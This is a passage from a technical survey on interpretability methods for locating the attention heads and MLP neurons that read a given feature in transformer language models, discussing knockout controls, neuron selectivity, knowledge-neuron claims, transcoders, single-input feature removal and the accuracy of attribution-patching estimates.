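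To test that, Huang measured the same five heads on the addition problems. Removing them worsened performance by 0.139 nats more on copying than on addition, where the effect was still about 0.27 nats, roughly two-thirds as large. Random sets of heads showed a difference at least as large in about 8% of draws (p = 0.078). Huang then repeated the experiment with 500 problems of each type, having decided beforehand to report the result whatever it was. The difference shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). The larger run confirmed that removing the heads impaired copying, but it did not provide good evidence that the effect was specific to copying. In DistilGPT2, the selected heads passed both tests.

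Addition was not an ideal comparison, because GPT-2 small can't add. The fall in log-probability on addition may therefore reflect damage to something more basic, such as the ability to predict that a number comes next. A one-nat drop may also not be equivalent for very unlikely and likely answers. A second task that the model performs well would be a better test.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) has a clearer example of specificity. The researchers zeroed four candidate heads in a model's first layer and measured both accuracy on the task of interest and the model's general loss on text:

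| Heads removed | Task accuracy | General loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 1.706 |
| The four candidates | 0.151 | 1.823 |
| Four other heads from the same layer | 0.847 | 1.802 |
| All 16 heads in the layer | 0.129 | 3.963 |

Knocking out either group of four did almost the same amount of general damage, but only knocking out the candidates destroyed the model's ability to do the task. General damage therefore can't easily explain that loss. With only one matched group and one random group, we don't know how much the result varies between groups. Huang's 1,000 draws provide that information.

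The same experiment shows why testing heads one at a time can mislead. Removing the four candidates separately lowered accuracy by 0.012, 0.036, 0.071 and 0.247, a total of 0.366, but removing them together lowered it by 0.692. Three of the four would look fairly unimportant in a ranking of single heads.

How researchers draw a random control also affects how easy it is to beat. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* draws random components only from outside the 20 that rank highest on its own measure. This keeps the strongest components out of the control, so beating it shows less than beating a random draw from the whole model. Huang's layer-matched sets exclude only the five heads under test, and the purely random sets exclude nothing.

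Li and Subramani show that even carefully constructed random controls can be far too lenient. For each circuit, they built a control set with the same number of heads and MLP layers, all from outside the circuit. On five of the six tasks, removing the circuit did clearly more harm than removing the control. They then removed the circuits for other tasks. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit with one of their two circuit-finding methods, and by 5.4 points more with the other.

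Circuits for unrelated tasks share many components. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits had 14 MLP layers and three attention heads in common. One of the heads attends mostly to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attend to the relevant tokens whatever the task is. A random control can't reveal such general-purpose components because most random components are unimportant for any task. Since MLP layers make up so much of these circuits, the result is weaker evidence about attention heads than about circuits as a whole, but a comparison across tasks is just as easy to make for heads. For a map of readers, this would mean comparing the heads selected for one feature with those selected for several unrelated features.

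### Are knockouts the strongest evidence available?

Kadem and Zheng (2026) review this research in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* and call head ablation the strongest available method for validating explanations of how a model works. They argue that attention weights are inadequate evidence. Researchers have found that very different attention patterns can lead to the same prediction, and that tokens with a lot of attention are often unimportant to the result, so observation can't show which patterns matter. A knockout changes the model and keeps the rest of the experiment the same, so they reason that if performance drops, the head must have been contributing.

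If an explanation is good, removing the parts it identifies as important should do a lot of harm, and removing the others should do little. Testing this requires an intervention, because correlations and attention maps don't show what happens when a part is removed.

This is a convincing case against relying on attention maps, but a drop in performance is weaker evidence of a head's contribution than it looks. Li and Janson's figures suggest that most of the effect of zeroing a typical component comes from spoofing. If so, a drop can come from the zeros the researcher inserted rather than from the loss of the component's normal output. Kadem and Zheng acknowledge this problem, which they call distribution shift, and note that the field has no principled way to tell when it invalidates a conclusion.

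Kadem and Zheng's other reservations bear more directly on whether a head reads a feature. One head can do several unrelated jobs, like the head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that joins both the parts of years and the pieces of long words. Knocking out such a head stops all its jobs at once, so the result can show that the head is important without showing which jobs or inputs make it important. They also point out that other heads may compensate after a knockout, which can make a head the model normally relies on look unnecessary.

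The ranking also depends on which methods knockouts are compared with. Kadem and Zheng compare them mainly with attention maps, gradients and other ways of estimating importance without removing anything. They don't compare them with interventions on a head's input, such as Kamath and colleagues' change to the colour features in the banana example. A knockout with a sensible replacement and matched controls is hard to improve on as evidence that a model needs a head, but an input intervention is stronger evidence that the head reads a particular feature, even when its effect on the final answer is small.

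## Finding the MLP layers and neurons that read a feature

A neuron has one input direction, or two in most recent models, so it can read a feature in fewer ways than an attention head can. But its nonlinear function can cancel a large input or let a small one through, and each layer contains thousands of neurons with overlapping roles.

### From input to activation

Kearney (2023), in *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models*, calls a neuron's input weights its read direction and its output weights its write direction. Let $w$ be the read direction and $b$ a bias, and split the stream into the feature $f d$ and everything else, $r$. In an older model such as GPT-2, the neuron's activation is

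$$a = \sigma\big(f\,(w\cdot d) + w\cdot r + b\big)$$

The alignment of $w$ with $d$ determines what the feature contributes inside the brackets, but its effect on $a$ also depends on $r$.

Suppose a neuron has a threshold of 1. Below that it outputs nothing, and above it, it outputs the excess. The feature supplies 0.8.

| Input from the rest of the stream | Output with the feature | Output without it | Effect of removing the feature |
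|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.8 |

The feature's contribution is the same in every row, but its effect ranges from 0 to the full 0.8. In the middle row, removing the other 0.5 would also return the output to 0, so each input has an effect of 0.3 on an output of 0.3, with no obvious way to divide the credit between them. Testing only texts like the first row would wrongly rule this neuron out, so the test texts should include some where the neuron is already active.

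Kearney tested how well read directions pick out simple properties of a token, such as being a past-tense verb or repeating an earlier token. For each of 12 properties, Kearney took several sets of directions in GPT-2 Medium, found the direction in each set that best separated tokens with the property from tokens without it, and measured its accuracy on new tokens. Read directions did best for most properties. Just before the second MLP layer, the best read direction identified repeated tokens with 94% accuracy, compared with 61% for the best single coordinate of the residual stream. Part of this advantage may come from there being 4,096 read directions to choose from but only 1,024 coordinates. No direction identified tokens that were third from last in a sentence with more than 66% accuracy.

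Kearney also found neurons that write along their own read direction, or against it. A neuron that writes against it erases some of what it reads. Knocking out such a neuron leaves more of the feature for later layers, so the behaviour under study may get stronger. A neuron therefore remains a candidate reader even if knocking it out raises the score.

### Two input vectors per neuron

Llama, Gemma, Qwen and many other recent models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron has two input vectors:

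$$a = s(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}}\cdot x)$$

The function $s$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to roughly zero. The first factor acts as a gate on the second, and a feature can enter through either factor.

A feature that enters only through $w_{\text{in}}$ has almost no effect while the gate is closed. If it enters only through $w_{\text{gate}}$, its effect can have either sign. Suppose the feature adds 2 to a gate input that is otherwise 0. If $s$ is Swish, a common choice, the first factor becomes 1.76. The activation is then 1.76 on text where the second factor is 1, and −1.76 on text where it is −1. Without the feature, the activation is 0 on both. If the two kinds of text are equally common, the activation has zero correlation with the feature, despite depending on it. Correlating the feature with the absolute value of the activation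 would find this neuron.

*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) compares these vectors in 12 models. In most neurons, the two input vectors are nearly perpendicular. They can still detect the same concept, just as (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular but each has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with (1, 1). Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. For example, one neuron in OLMo-7B promotes the word "well" when both of its inputs indicate that "well" is likely, such as after "Oh". When a neuron reads a feature through both vectors, the feature's effect grows roughly with the square of its strength, so halving the feature could cut the activation to about a quarter.

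The sign of the effect can also change with the context, because Swish is slightly negative for small negative inputs. Gerstner and Schütze found such a neuron in OLMo-7B's last layer. Judging by its weights, it should suppress the word "again" when the stream already points towards that word. But after words such as "once", the gate is slightly negative, and the neuron promotes "again" instead.

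In Llama-3.2-3B, about a quarter of neurons write in roughly the same direction as one of their input vectors, or the opposite direction, and the share rises to half in some early-middle layers. A feature's measured strength after an MLP layer will therefore often reflect what the neurons that read it have just added or removed. Gerstner and Schütze ran no knockouts and chose example neurons that were easy to interpret, so their account of what these neurons are for is still a hypothesis.

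### Knocking out a layer, a group or one neuron

Knocking out a whole MLP layer shows whether a behaviour depends on anything the layer computes. Like the MLP gain of a direction, the result doesn't identify the neurons responsible. It can also average out opposite effects.

In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) measured how the last MLP layer of GPT-2 small changes the probability of the correct next token. The effect depended on how many neurons were firing in a group of seven that are active on most ordinary text. When none fired, the layer raised the probability by 0.187 on average. When all seven fired, the layer lowered it by 0.020. All seven fired on 77,950 tokens, compared with 206 where none did, so the average over all tokens is about −0.01. Someone who saw only that average would conclude that the layer is slightly harmful and miss the tokens where it helps most.

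A single-neuron knockout is more precise, but there are many neurons to test. GPT-2 small has 36,864, and Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752. Removing one neuron often has little effect, and several neurons may do the same job. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, warn that this redundancy can make something essential look unimportant, as it can with heads.

Knocking out neurons as a group reveals some of this redundancy. Balogh separately zeroed three groups of neurons in GPT-2's last MLP layer, which changed perplexity (a measure of prediction error) by +0.2%, +1.3% and −0.3%. Zeroing all 20 neurons together raised perplexity by 2.1%, more than the 1.2% sum of the separate changes. The group that raised perplexity by only 0.2% produced more than half of the 20 neurons' output by size, so a large output is a poor guide to importance. A group knockout doesn't show which neurons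 matter or whether they all read the same feature.

The first MLP layer of a small model needs special care because knocking it out tends to damage everything the model does. Only one attention layer comes before it, so its input is mostly the embedding of the current token. Its output probably works as a second, richer embedding that all later layers rely on. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* supports this explanation with evidence from GPT-2 small, where the features it found in this layer tend to respond to single tokens. The active features in this layer revealed so much of a prompt that the researchers left them out of some tests in which they interpreted a feature without seeing the text.

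Knocking out this layer is therefore a little like corrupting the prompt, so the layer would look important for almost any feature, whether or not it reads that feature. A gentler test replaces the layer's output with its average output for the same token in other contexts. This preserves the token's identity and removes only what the context added, but it can't detect whether the layer reads a feature that the token alone determines.

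### Selective neurons and important neurons

It seems natural to assume that a neuron that responds to only one thing must be important for that thing. Researchers tested this assumption in image classifiers before most work on language-model neurons. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018), the measure of selectivity compares a unit's average activity on its favourite class of image, $\mu_{\max}$, with its average on all the others, $\mu_{-\max}$:

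$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

A unit that is equally active for every class has a selectivity of 0, and one active for a single class has a selectivity of 1. Morcos and colleagues set units to zero one at a time and measured the increase in the network's error. In a small network that recognised handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and this increase was 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so zeroing the more selective units tended to increase the error less.

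Depth explains some of this, because selectivity rose in later layers while damage fell, so pooling the layers could produce a negative correlation by itself. When Morcos and colleagues looked at each layer of the CIFAR-10 network separately, the correlation was negative mainly in the early layers and absent in the later ones. They also cautioned that they had measured selectivity for classes, not features. Setting units to their mean did more damage than setting them to zero, the reverse of the usual result for GPT-2's heads, so the best replacement value for one kind of component may be a poor choice for another.

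Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that overall error was the wrong measure. They removed a unit that responded to beds from a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. A 23-point fall in one class out of 365 lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. Across units, higher selectivity predicted a larger drop in accuracy on the worst-affected class, but not a larger drop overall.

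The largest of 365 drops is likely to look large for almost any unit. But the affected classes were usually related to what the unit responded to, which is harder to explain by chance. For example, removing a unit that responded to waterfalls hurt performance on the classes for waterfalls, fountains and hot springs. These class-specific effects are another reason to measure the effect of a knockout in a language model separately on texts that contain the feature.

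Leavitt and Morcos then tested whether networks can perform well without selective units. They added a term to the training objective that penalised selectivity. One network reached the same accuracy with 2.5 times less selectivity, and lost about 2 points of accuracy when selectivity was close to zero. Another network's accuracy improved by over 2 points. This is strong evidence that a network can perform well without selective units, but a network trained without the penalty may still use the ones it has learned.

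Leavitt and Morcos also describe mixed results for language models. In one experiment, knocking out neurons selective for linguistic features did more damage than knocking out less selective ones. In another, researchers knocked out the "sentiment neuron", which tracks whether a review is positive. Leavitt and Morcos call the effect equivocal, while *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) calls it minimal.

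Selectivity and knockouts can disagree, as induction scores and knockouts can for heads, because only knockout results reflect how much the network's performance depends on the output. An unselective neuron can also be important because it reads many features at once.

### Do MLP neurons store facts?

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, proposed that a few neurons express each fact a model knows. They tested BERT on fill-in-the-blank prompts for 27,738 facts, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". Let $P(a)$ be the probability of the right answer when a neuron's activation is $a$, and let $\bar a$ be its normal activation. They scored each neuron by

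$$\text{Attr} = \bar a \int_0^1 P'(\alpha \bar a)\, d\alpha = P(\bar a) - P(0)$$

They estimated the integral in 20 steps and kept the high-scoring neurons that appeared across many wordings of the prompt, an average of 4.13 per fact. Setting these neurons to zero reduced the probability of the right answer by an average of 29.03%, for example from 0.50 to about 0.35. Zeroing a similar number of neurons chosen for high activation reduced it by only 1.47%.

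This comparison is less impressive than it looks. The score equals the effect of zeroing that neuron alone, as shown by the second equality in the formula, which follows from basic calculus. Dai and colleagues therefore selected their neurons for the effect they later measured, but did not select the comparison neurons that way. A fairer comparison would use neurons selected in the same way for other facts.

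Their other results are more informative. Facts about different relations, such as capitals and birthplaces, shared almost no neurons. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 on new web texts that mentioned both a fact's subject and its answer (with the answer hidden), but 0.019 on texts that mentioned only the subject. This is evidence about the neurons' inputs, and so about what they read, but it is correlational.

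*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same method to grammar. In BERT, the method found one neuron for singular words such as "this" and another for plural words such as "these". Zeroing the plural neuron made plural words less likely, including "several" and "various", which the researchers had not used to find it. But it also made "scattered" less likely, which often accompanies plurals but can also describe a singular noun. Zeroing the neurons reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a right and a wrong form.

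Niu and colleagues argue that such neurons hold patterns of word use rather than knowledge, and that the rest of the model determines the final choice. The small number of overturned choices is a good argument against a fact or rule being stored in two neurons. However, it is little help in judging whether those neurons read a feature, because a neuron can read a feature and shift probabilities without changing the model's first choice.

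Balogh's April 2026 study describes 27 neurons in GPT-2 small's last MLP layer as a routing system that adjusts predictions according to how predictable the text is. Balogh applied Dai and colleagues' scoring method to this layer on 20 factual prompts. On average, 7.3 of the top 20 neurons for each prompt belonged to the routing system, and eight of the system's neurons were in the top 20 for at least 16 prompts. If these neurons stored separate facts, the top 20 should have varied more between prompts. Zeroing each prompt's top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer for 17 prompts, and by an average of 8.0 percentage points across all 20. Balogh argues that these neurons push predictions towards common words such as "the", so removing them lets through factual information that attention heads have already supplied.

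The rise is surprising because zeroing a single neuron with a positive score should lower the probability. The ranking may have included neurons with large negative scores, or zeroing 20 neurons together may have a different effect from zeroing each one alone. Several of the recurring neurons fire on more than three quarters of all tokens, so some of the rise could also come from removing a constant contribution. Mean ablation would show how much of the rise comes from this, and zeroing 20 other neurons from the same layer would be a useful control.

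The study is good evidence that this scoring method can select general-purpose neurons in GPT-2's last layer. It doesn't establish where the model stores facts, because it didn't test the earlier layers in the same way. It also doesn't overturn the BERT results, where different kinds of fact had different neurons.

Neuron 2123, one of the 27, also shows that a strong correlation doesn't imply importance. Balogh compares it to a vote counter, whose removal doesn't change the election. Strong activity in the neuron reliably indicates that the routing system is intervening, but zeroing it changes perplexity by less than 0.1%.

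### A shorter list of units to test

Testing hundreds of thousands of neurons one at a time is rarely practical. One way to shorten the list is to replace an MLP layer with a *transcoder*, a wider network that imitates the layer with few units active at once. For an MLP input $x$, it computes

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

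A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, whereas an SAE reconstructs the activations it receives. Training minimises $\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$, where $\text{TC}(x)$ is the transcoder's output and the second term penalises the activations $z$ of its units. Each unit has its own input vector $e_j$, so a feature with direction $d$ and strength $f$ contributes $f\,(e_j\cdot d)$ to the unit's pre-activation, as it would for an ungated neuron.

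*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* tested this on prompts like "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", where GPT-2 small should continue with a later year. For one MLP layer, the researchers kept only the transcoder features or neurons whose activity varied most across 100 such prompts, and set the rest to zero. With fewer than 24 units, transcoder features performed better than the same number of neurons. Adding the 24th feature sharply reduced performance, apparently because it raised the scores of all the years about equally. The full transcoder also performed worse than the original layer.

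Because of that remaining error, the transcoder may fail to reproduce the real layer's response to a feature, or a transcoder unit may respond when the real layer does not. Knocking out a unit inside the transcoder tests only the transcoder, so it's safer to use it to choose candidates and then test them with the original layer in place.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) work with the model's own neurons instead of training a replacement. They run the model on a text, then treat its nonlinear parts as linear around the values those parts took on that text. They hold fixed the attention weights, the normalisation factors and the factor by which each gate scales its input. A single backward pass then estimates every neuron's contribution to the answer.

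The researchers tested the method on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using 300 pairs of sentences to choose neurons and 40 new pairs to test them. About 200 neurons were enough to keep the model's preference for the right verb form almost intact when all the other neurons were set to their means. When the researchers set the chosen neurons to their means instead, the preference almost disappeared. They ran these tests on the original model, so errors in the linear approximation could affect which neurons they chose but not the measured results.

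For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the method returned 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Across 50 similar questions, changing the activation of one "say a capital" neuron could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. This result is direct evidence of what the neuron's output does, but the experiment didn't test which features make the neuron active.

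The list also depends on the answer chosen, so a neuron that reads "Texas" but affects only other answers won't appear on it. To find the neurons that read a feature, whichever answers they affect, a researcher could instead estimate the feature's contribution to each neuron's activation. Arora and colleagues make similar estimates for links between neurons.

The linear approximation would then affect the results more directly. In gated neurons, the method splits credit equally between the two factors. If a feature supplies all of the second factor while something else opens the gate, removing the feature reduces the neuron's activation to zero, but the method credits the feature with only half of that activation. In the threshold example, a similar approximation would credit the feature with 0.8 when removing it changes the output by 0.3. With a few hundred candidates, though, a researcher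 can measure each effect directly.

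## Removing the feature from one component's input

A knockout shows that a component matters, but not which feature it reads, because the knockout doesn't change the component's input. Deleting a feature from the whole residual stream changes every component's input at once, so any of them could be responsible for the effect.

Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, used a thorough form of whole-stream deletion on models that take images as well as text. At every layer, they removed a feature's direction from the attention output, the MLP output and the stream itself, so that no component could write it back. In PaliGemma 2, a Google model, deleting a feature for "right side of" cut accuracy by 30.6 percentage points on spatial questions that strongly activated it, but changed accuracy on general questions about images by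 only 0.3 points. The model evidently uses that direction, but the result doesn't show which heads or MLP layers read it. For some features, Batra and colleagues also ranked attention heads by how much each contributed to the feature's strength. That ranking finds the heads that supply the feature, not the components later in the model that read it.

### Subtracting from one input

Single-input removal, which distinguished the two heads in the toy model, changes one component's input and leaves the inputs to all other components unchanged. For an attention head, the procedure is as follows.

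1. Run the model on texts where the feature is active. Record the residual stream $x_i$ that enters the head's layer, the feature's strength $f_i$ at each position, and the head's attention weights and output.
2. Choose the head's query, key or value input, and replace $x_i$ with $x_i - f_i d$ in that input only.
3. Recompute the head's attention weights and output.
4. Put the new output into the model in place of the old one, run the later layers, and measure the change in the model's answer.
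5. Repeat the test with other features that are active on the same tokens, scaled so that each subtraction removes a vector of the same length.

If we ignore normalisation, subtracting the feature from a head's input removes exactly the term that the feature adds to the head's attention scores when the head reads it through queries or keys, or to the head's output when the head reads it through values.

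Step 3 tests whether the head reads the feature, and step 4 tests whether the model's answer depends on it. A head can read the feature even when the answer doesn't depend on it. Suppose a head gives two positions scores of 3 and 1, so they receive 88% and 12% of its attention, and the feature in the query contributes 2 of the first position's 3 points. Removing the feature leaves both scores at 1, and the head splits its attention evenly. This shows that the head reads the feature, but if the two positions hold similar content, its output will hardly change, and neither will the answer.

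An MLP layer has only one input, so the feature has to be removed only once. Recomputing the layer without the feature also shows how much each of its neurons changes.

Subtracting the whole feature makes sense for an SAE feature, because its strength is zero on most tokens. A direction from a probe or a difference of averages may never have a strength of zero in real text. In that case, it is safer to replace the strength $f$ with the strength $f'$ from a comparable text that lacks the property, which changes the input to $x + (f' - f)d$.

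### Normalisation and shared keys

A head receives the stream only after normalisation, which in GPT-2 subtracts the average entry $\bar x$ from every entry, divides by the standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, and multiplies by learned weights $\gamma$. If we subtract the feature before normalising, $\sigma(x)$ shrinks and the rest of the normalised stream grows. Removing a feature that accounts for a fifth of the stream's squared length magnifies the rest by about 12%. That is enough to raise an attention weight from 0.88 to 0.90 in a head that doesn't read the feature.

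To prevent this, we can keep the divisor from the normal run and subtract the feature afterwards:

$$n(x) - \frac{f\,\gamma\odot(d-\bar d)}{\sigma(x)}$$

Here $\odot$ is entrywise multiplication. This version fits the definition of reading because only the feature changes. Recomputing the divisor instead shows what the head would have done if no earlier layer had written the feature. Subtracting the feature from the stream itself, as Liu and Deng did, normally also recomputes the divisor. If the two versions give clearly different results, both are worth reporting.

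Shared keys and values are another complication. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) explains that several query heads may use the same key and value head in grouped-query attention. Llama 3.1 70B has 64 query heads in each layer but only eight sets of keys and values, so removing a feature from one set of keys changes the attention of eight heads. These heads may respond differently because they have different queries. Giving each head its own copy of the keys and editing one copy at a time solves this problem.

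Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) faced the same ambiguity in *Weight Patching* when they moved individual heads' weights from one model into another. They moved only the query and output matrices, which belong to a single head. That approach doesn't work for finding heads that read a feature, because it would leave key and value reading untested.

### Counting the runs

GPT-2 small has 144 heads with three inputs each, so testing every head for one feature takes 432 runs over the chosen texts, plus 12 for the MLP layers. A model with 5,120 heads needs 15,360 runs for the heads alone. Testing 1,000 features in that model would take more than 15 million runs.

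Much of this computation is unnecessary if the question is only whether a head reads the feature. Steps 2 and 3 use only the recorded stream and the head's own weights, so one ordinary run supplies the inputs for testing every head. Only heads that respond to the removal then need the full run in step 4. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) did a similar calculation for changed queries and keys in *AtP*, and recomputing the attention weights for all of them took less computation than two ordinary runs of the model.

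### Estimating the effect with a gradient

When even those runs are too many, a gradient can estimate the effect on the answer. Let $M$ be a measure of the answer, such as a difference between two logits, and let $x_i^{Q,h}$ be the copy of the stream that goes into head $h$'s query. Then

$$\Delta M \approx -f_i\; d\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial x_i^{Q,h}}$$

The gradient is the rate at which $M$ changes for a very small change in that input. The estimate assumes this rate stays constant as we remove the whole feature. One backward pass gives the gradients for every head's query, key and value inputs and for every MLP layer. Because the gradients don't depend on $d$, we can reuse them for every other feature that is active in the text.

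This is a version of *attribution patching*, which estimates the effects of ordinary patching. Attribution patching needs two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts. Removing a feature takes one fewer forward pass because the replacement input is already known.

#### Flat regions and cancelling effects

The constant-rate assumption fails badly when the softmax is saturated, meaning that one position receives almost all the attention. Suppose one of two positions scores 6 higher than the other, so it receives 99.8% of the attention, and the feature supplies 8 of that difference. Removing the feature would reduce the position's share to 12%, a fall of 88 percentage points. But because the softmax is nearly flat at the starting point, the gradient-based estimate is a fall of only 2 points. The head would therefore rank near the bottom of the list even though it depends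 almost entirely on the feature.

Positions that receive almost no attention have the same problem. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a small attention weight $\alpha$ becomes large only after its score has changed by about $\log(1/\alpha)$. For a weight of 0.001, that change is about 6.9, and a gradient taken at the start is a poor guide to the effect at the end.

Kramár and colleagues found many such misses among queries and keys in Pythia-12B, an open research model. Their remedy is to recompute the softmax exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the model:

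$$\Delta M \approx \sum_j (A'_{ij} - A_{ij})\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial A_{ij}}$$

Here $A'_{ij}$ are the attention weights after the change. For single-input removal, this costs little extra because step 3 has already produced them.

Kramár and colleagues also describe how cancellation can hide a component's effect. Suppose a component raises the answer's score by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.1. If the gradient estimates the indirect effect as −1.0 instead of −0.9, the estimated total is zero. They reduce the cancellation by ignoring the effects that run through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates, but this requires one backward pass per layer.

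#### How large the errors are

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared gradient estimates with exact patching in models of up to 9 billion parameters. They measured the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. They also tested a correction for the gradient's rate of change. For removing a feature, the correction would add $\tfrac12 f^2\, d^\top H d$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$. Another version, which needs more computation, applies the correction in five small steps.

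| Model and task | Gradient alone | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, completing names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, completing names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, completing names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, recalling facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The correction works well for names when applied in small steps, but it barely helps with facts. Researchers looking for heads that read a feature during factual recall should therefore use exact tests for anything important.

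Errors of this size can change which heads look important. In GPT-2 small's name-completion task, head L4H11 had the seventh-largest true effect, but it ranked 27th by the gradient estimate and 12th after the one-step correction. Zhang and Wang recommend screening every component with the gradient, flagging those where the correction would be large relative to the estimate, and correcting only those. In Pythia-410M, their suggested threshold flagged 40% of components. These included 89% of the components whose estimates were wrong by more than half, although most of the flagged estimates had smaller errors.

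Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to nonlinear behaviour later in the network, and argue that repairs at the component itself miss it. They patched whole heads and MLP neurons, whereas Kramár and colleagues found the problem of saturated attention in separate queries and keys, which feed straight into a softmax. This difference may explain why the two accounts seem to conflict. Removing the feature from one component's input also changes queries and keys, so it is worth computing the softmax exactly, even if later layers add errors.

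Exact measurements can also improve the remaining estimates. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) gives a GPT-2 example in which four components accounted for 80% of the error, and components tended to have similar errors on different prompts. The researchers measured these errors on a few prompts and used them to adjust the estimates for others. For attention heads in two Qwen models, this reduced the error in average effects on factual completion by 75–79%. The second-derivative correction had done little on this kind of task.

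The accuracy of gradient estimates also depends on the model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested two models that control robots. In one, the estimates had a correlation of 0.946 with the exact effects. In the other, changing direction words had the largest positive estimated effect of any type of change, but the true effect was negative. In an early test on individual connections between components, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the exact effects.

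The gradient method is still attractive because it is much faster. Sun and colleagues compared exact and gradient-based versions of their weight experiment in Llama-2-13B. Testing every neuron exactly took about 20 days of computing, while the gradient version took 28 seconds. The two lists of the top 1,000 neurons overlapped by about half, and the lists of the top 20 heads overlapped by 66%.

When gradients are used only to choose which components to test exactly, missing a reader is worse than a false alarm, because the exact test will rule out the false alarm. Kramár and colleagues therefore suggest patching random groups of the components that were screened out, to estimate how much the screen could have missed. These accuracy figures all come from replacing whole activations or weights. Removing one feature is usually a smaller change, so the gradient estimates should be more accurate,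 but these studies did not test that.

### What a digit's position passes on

The base-digit study shows why it matters to test the input and not just decode it. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers to convert numbers between bases, one digit at a time. Each prompt gives a number $N$ from 0 to 999, a base $B$ from 2 to 30, and a digit position $D$, counted from zero at the right. The answer is

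$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

For example, 255 in base 16 has the digits 15 and 15, so the answer is 15 for $D = 0$ and $D = 1$, and 0 for $D = 2$. Three ten-layer networks averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of numbers and bases not seen in training.

The formula suggests that a network might compute $B^D$, divide $N$ by it, round down and take the remainder. Linear probes seemed to support this. For each quantity, the table shows the best probe's $R^2$, the share of the quantity's variation that the probe explained. Layers are numbered from 0.

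| Quantity | Best probe | Where | Predicted from $N$, $B$ and $D$ alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $B^D$ | 1.00 | Token for $D$, layer 0 | 0.25 |
| $N/B^D$, before and after rounding | 0.96 | Token for $D$, layer 2 | 0.50 |
| The answer | 0.94 | Output position, layer 9 | 0.33 |

The last column rules out a simple linear relationship with the three inputs. But Darade and Thorat could decode some of the intermediate quantities from the same networks before training, in some cases nearly as well as afterwards. An untrained attention layer still mixes information from earlier tokens into the stream, and a probe can use that mixture. A high $R^2$ therefore doesn't show that the network learned to compute the quantity, let alone that anything reads it.

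#### Blocking attention

Darade and Thorat then stopped the positions that produce the answer from attending to the $D$ token. They set those attention scores to $-10^9$ before the softmax, which makes the weights zero. The $D$ token kept its own residual stream, and every other connection stayed open.

| Layers with attention blocked | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.83% |
| 0–1 | 73.08% |
| 0–2 | 55.85% |
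| All (0–9) | 32.06% |
| 4–9 | 99.75% |
| 2–9 | 91.04% |
| 1–9 | 35.06% |

Layer 1 matters most. Blocking all the later layers leaves accuracy at 91%, but blocking layer 1 as well reduces it to about a third. Attention in layer 1 reads the residual stream after layer 0, before the point where the probe decodes the quotients best. This hints that the output positions don't read the quotients, but the evidence is inconclusive because the probe could already decode them quite well after layer 0. Blocking cuts off everything the $D$ token could pass on, so it identifies the route the information takes but not which feature is passed.

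#### Keys and values from a donor

To find out what the route carries, Darade and Thorat ran the network on a second prompt, the donor. Each donor differed from the original prompt in exactly one of the three inputs and had a different answer. They replaced the original keys and values at the $D$ token with the donor's, but only where the output positions use them.

| Donor differs in | Original answer | Donor's answer |
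|---|---|---|
| Number $N$ | 100% | 0% |
| Base $B$ | 100% | 0% |
| Digit position $D$ | 0% | 99.84% |

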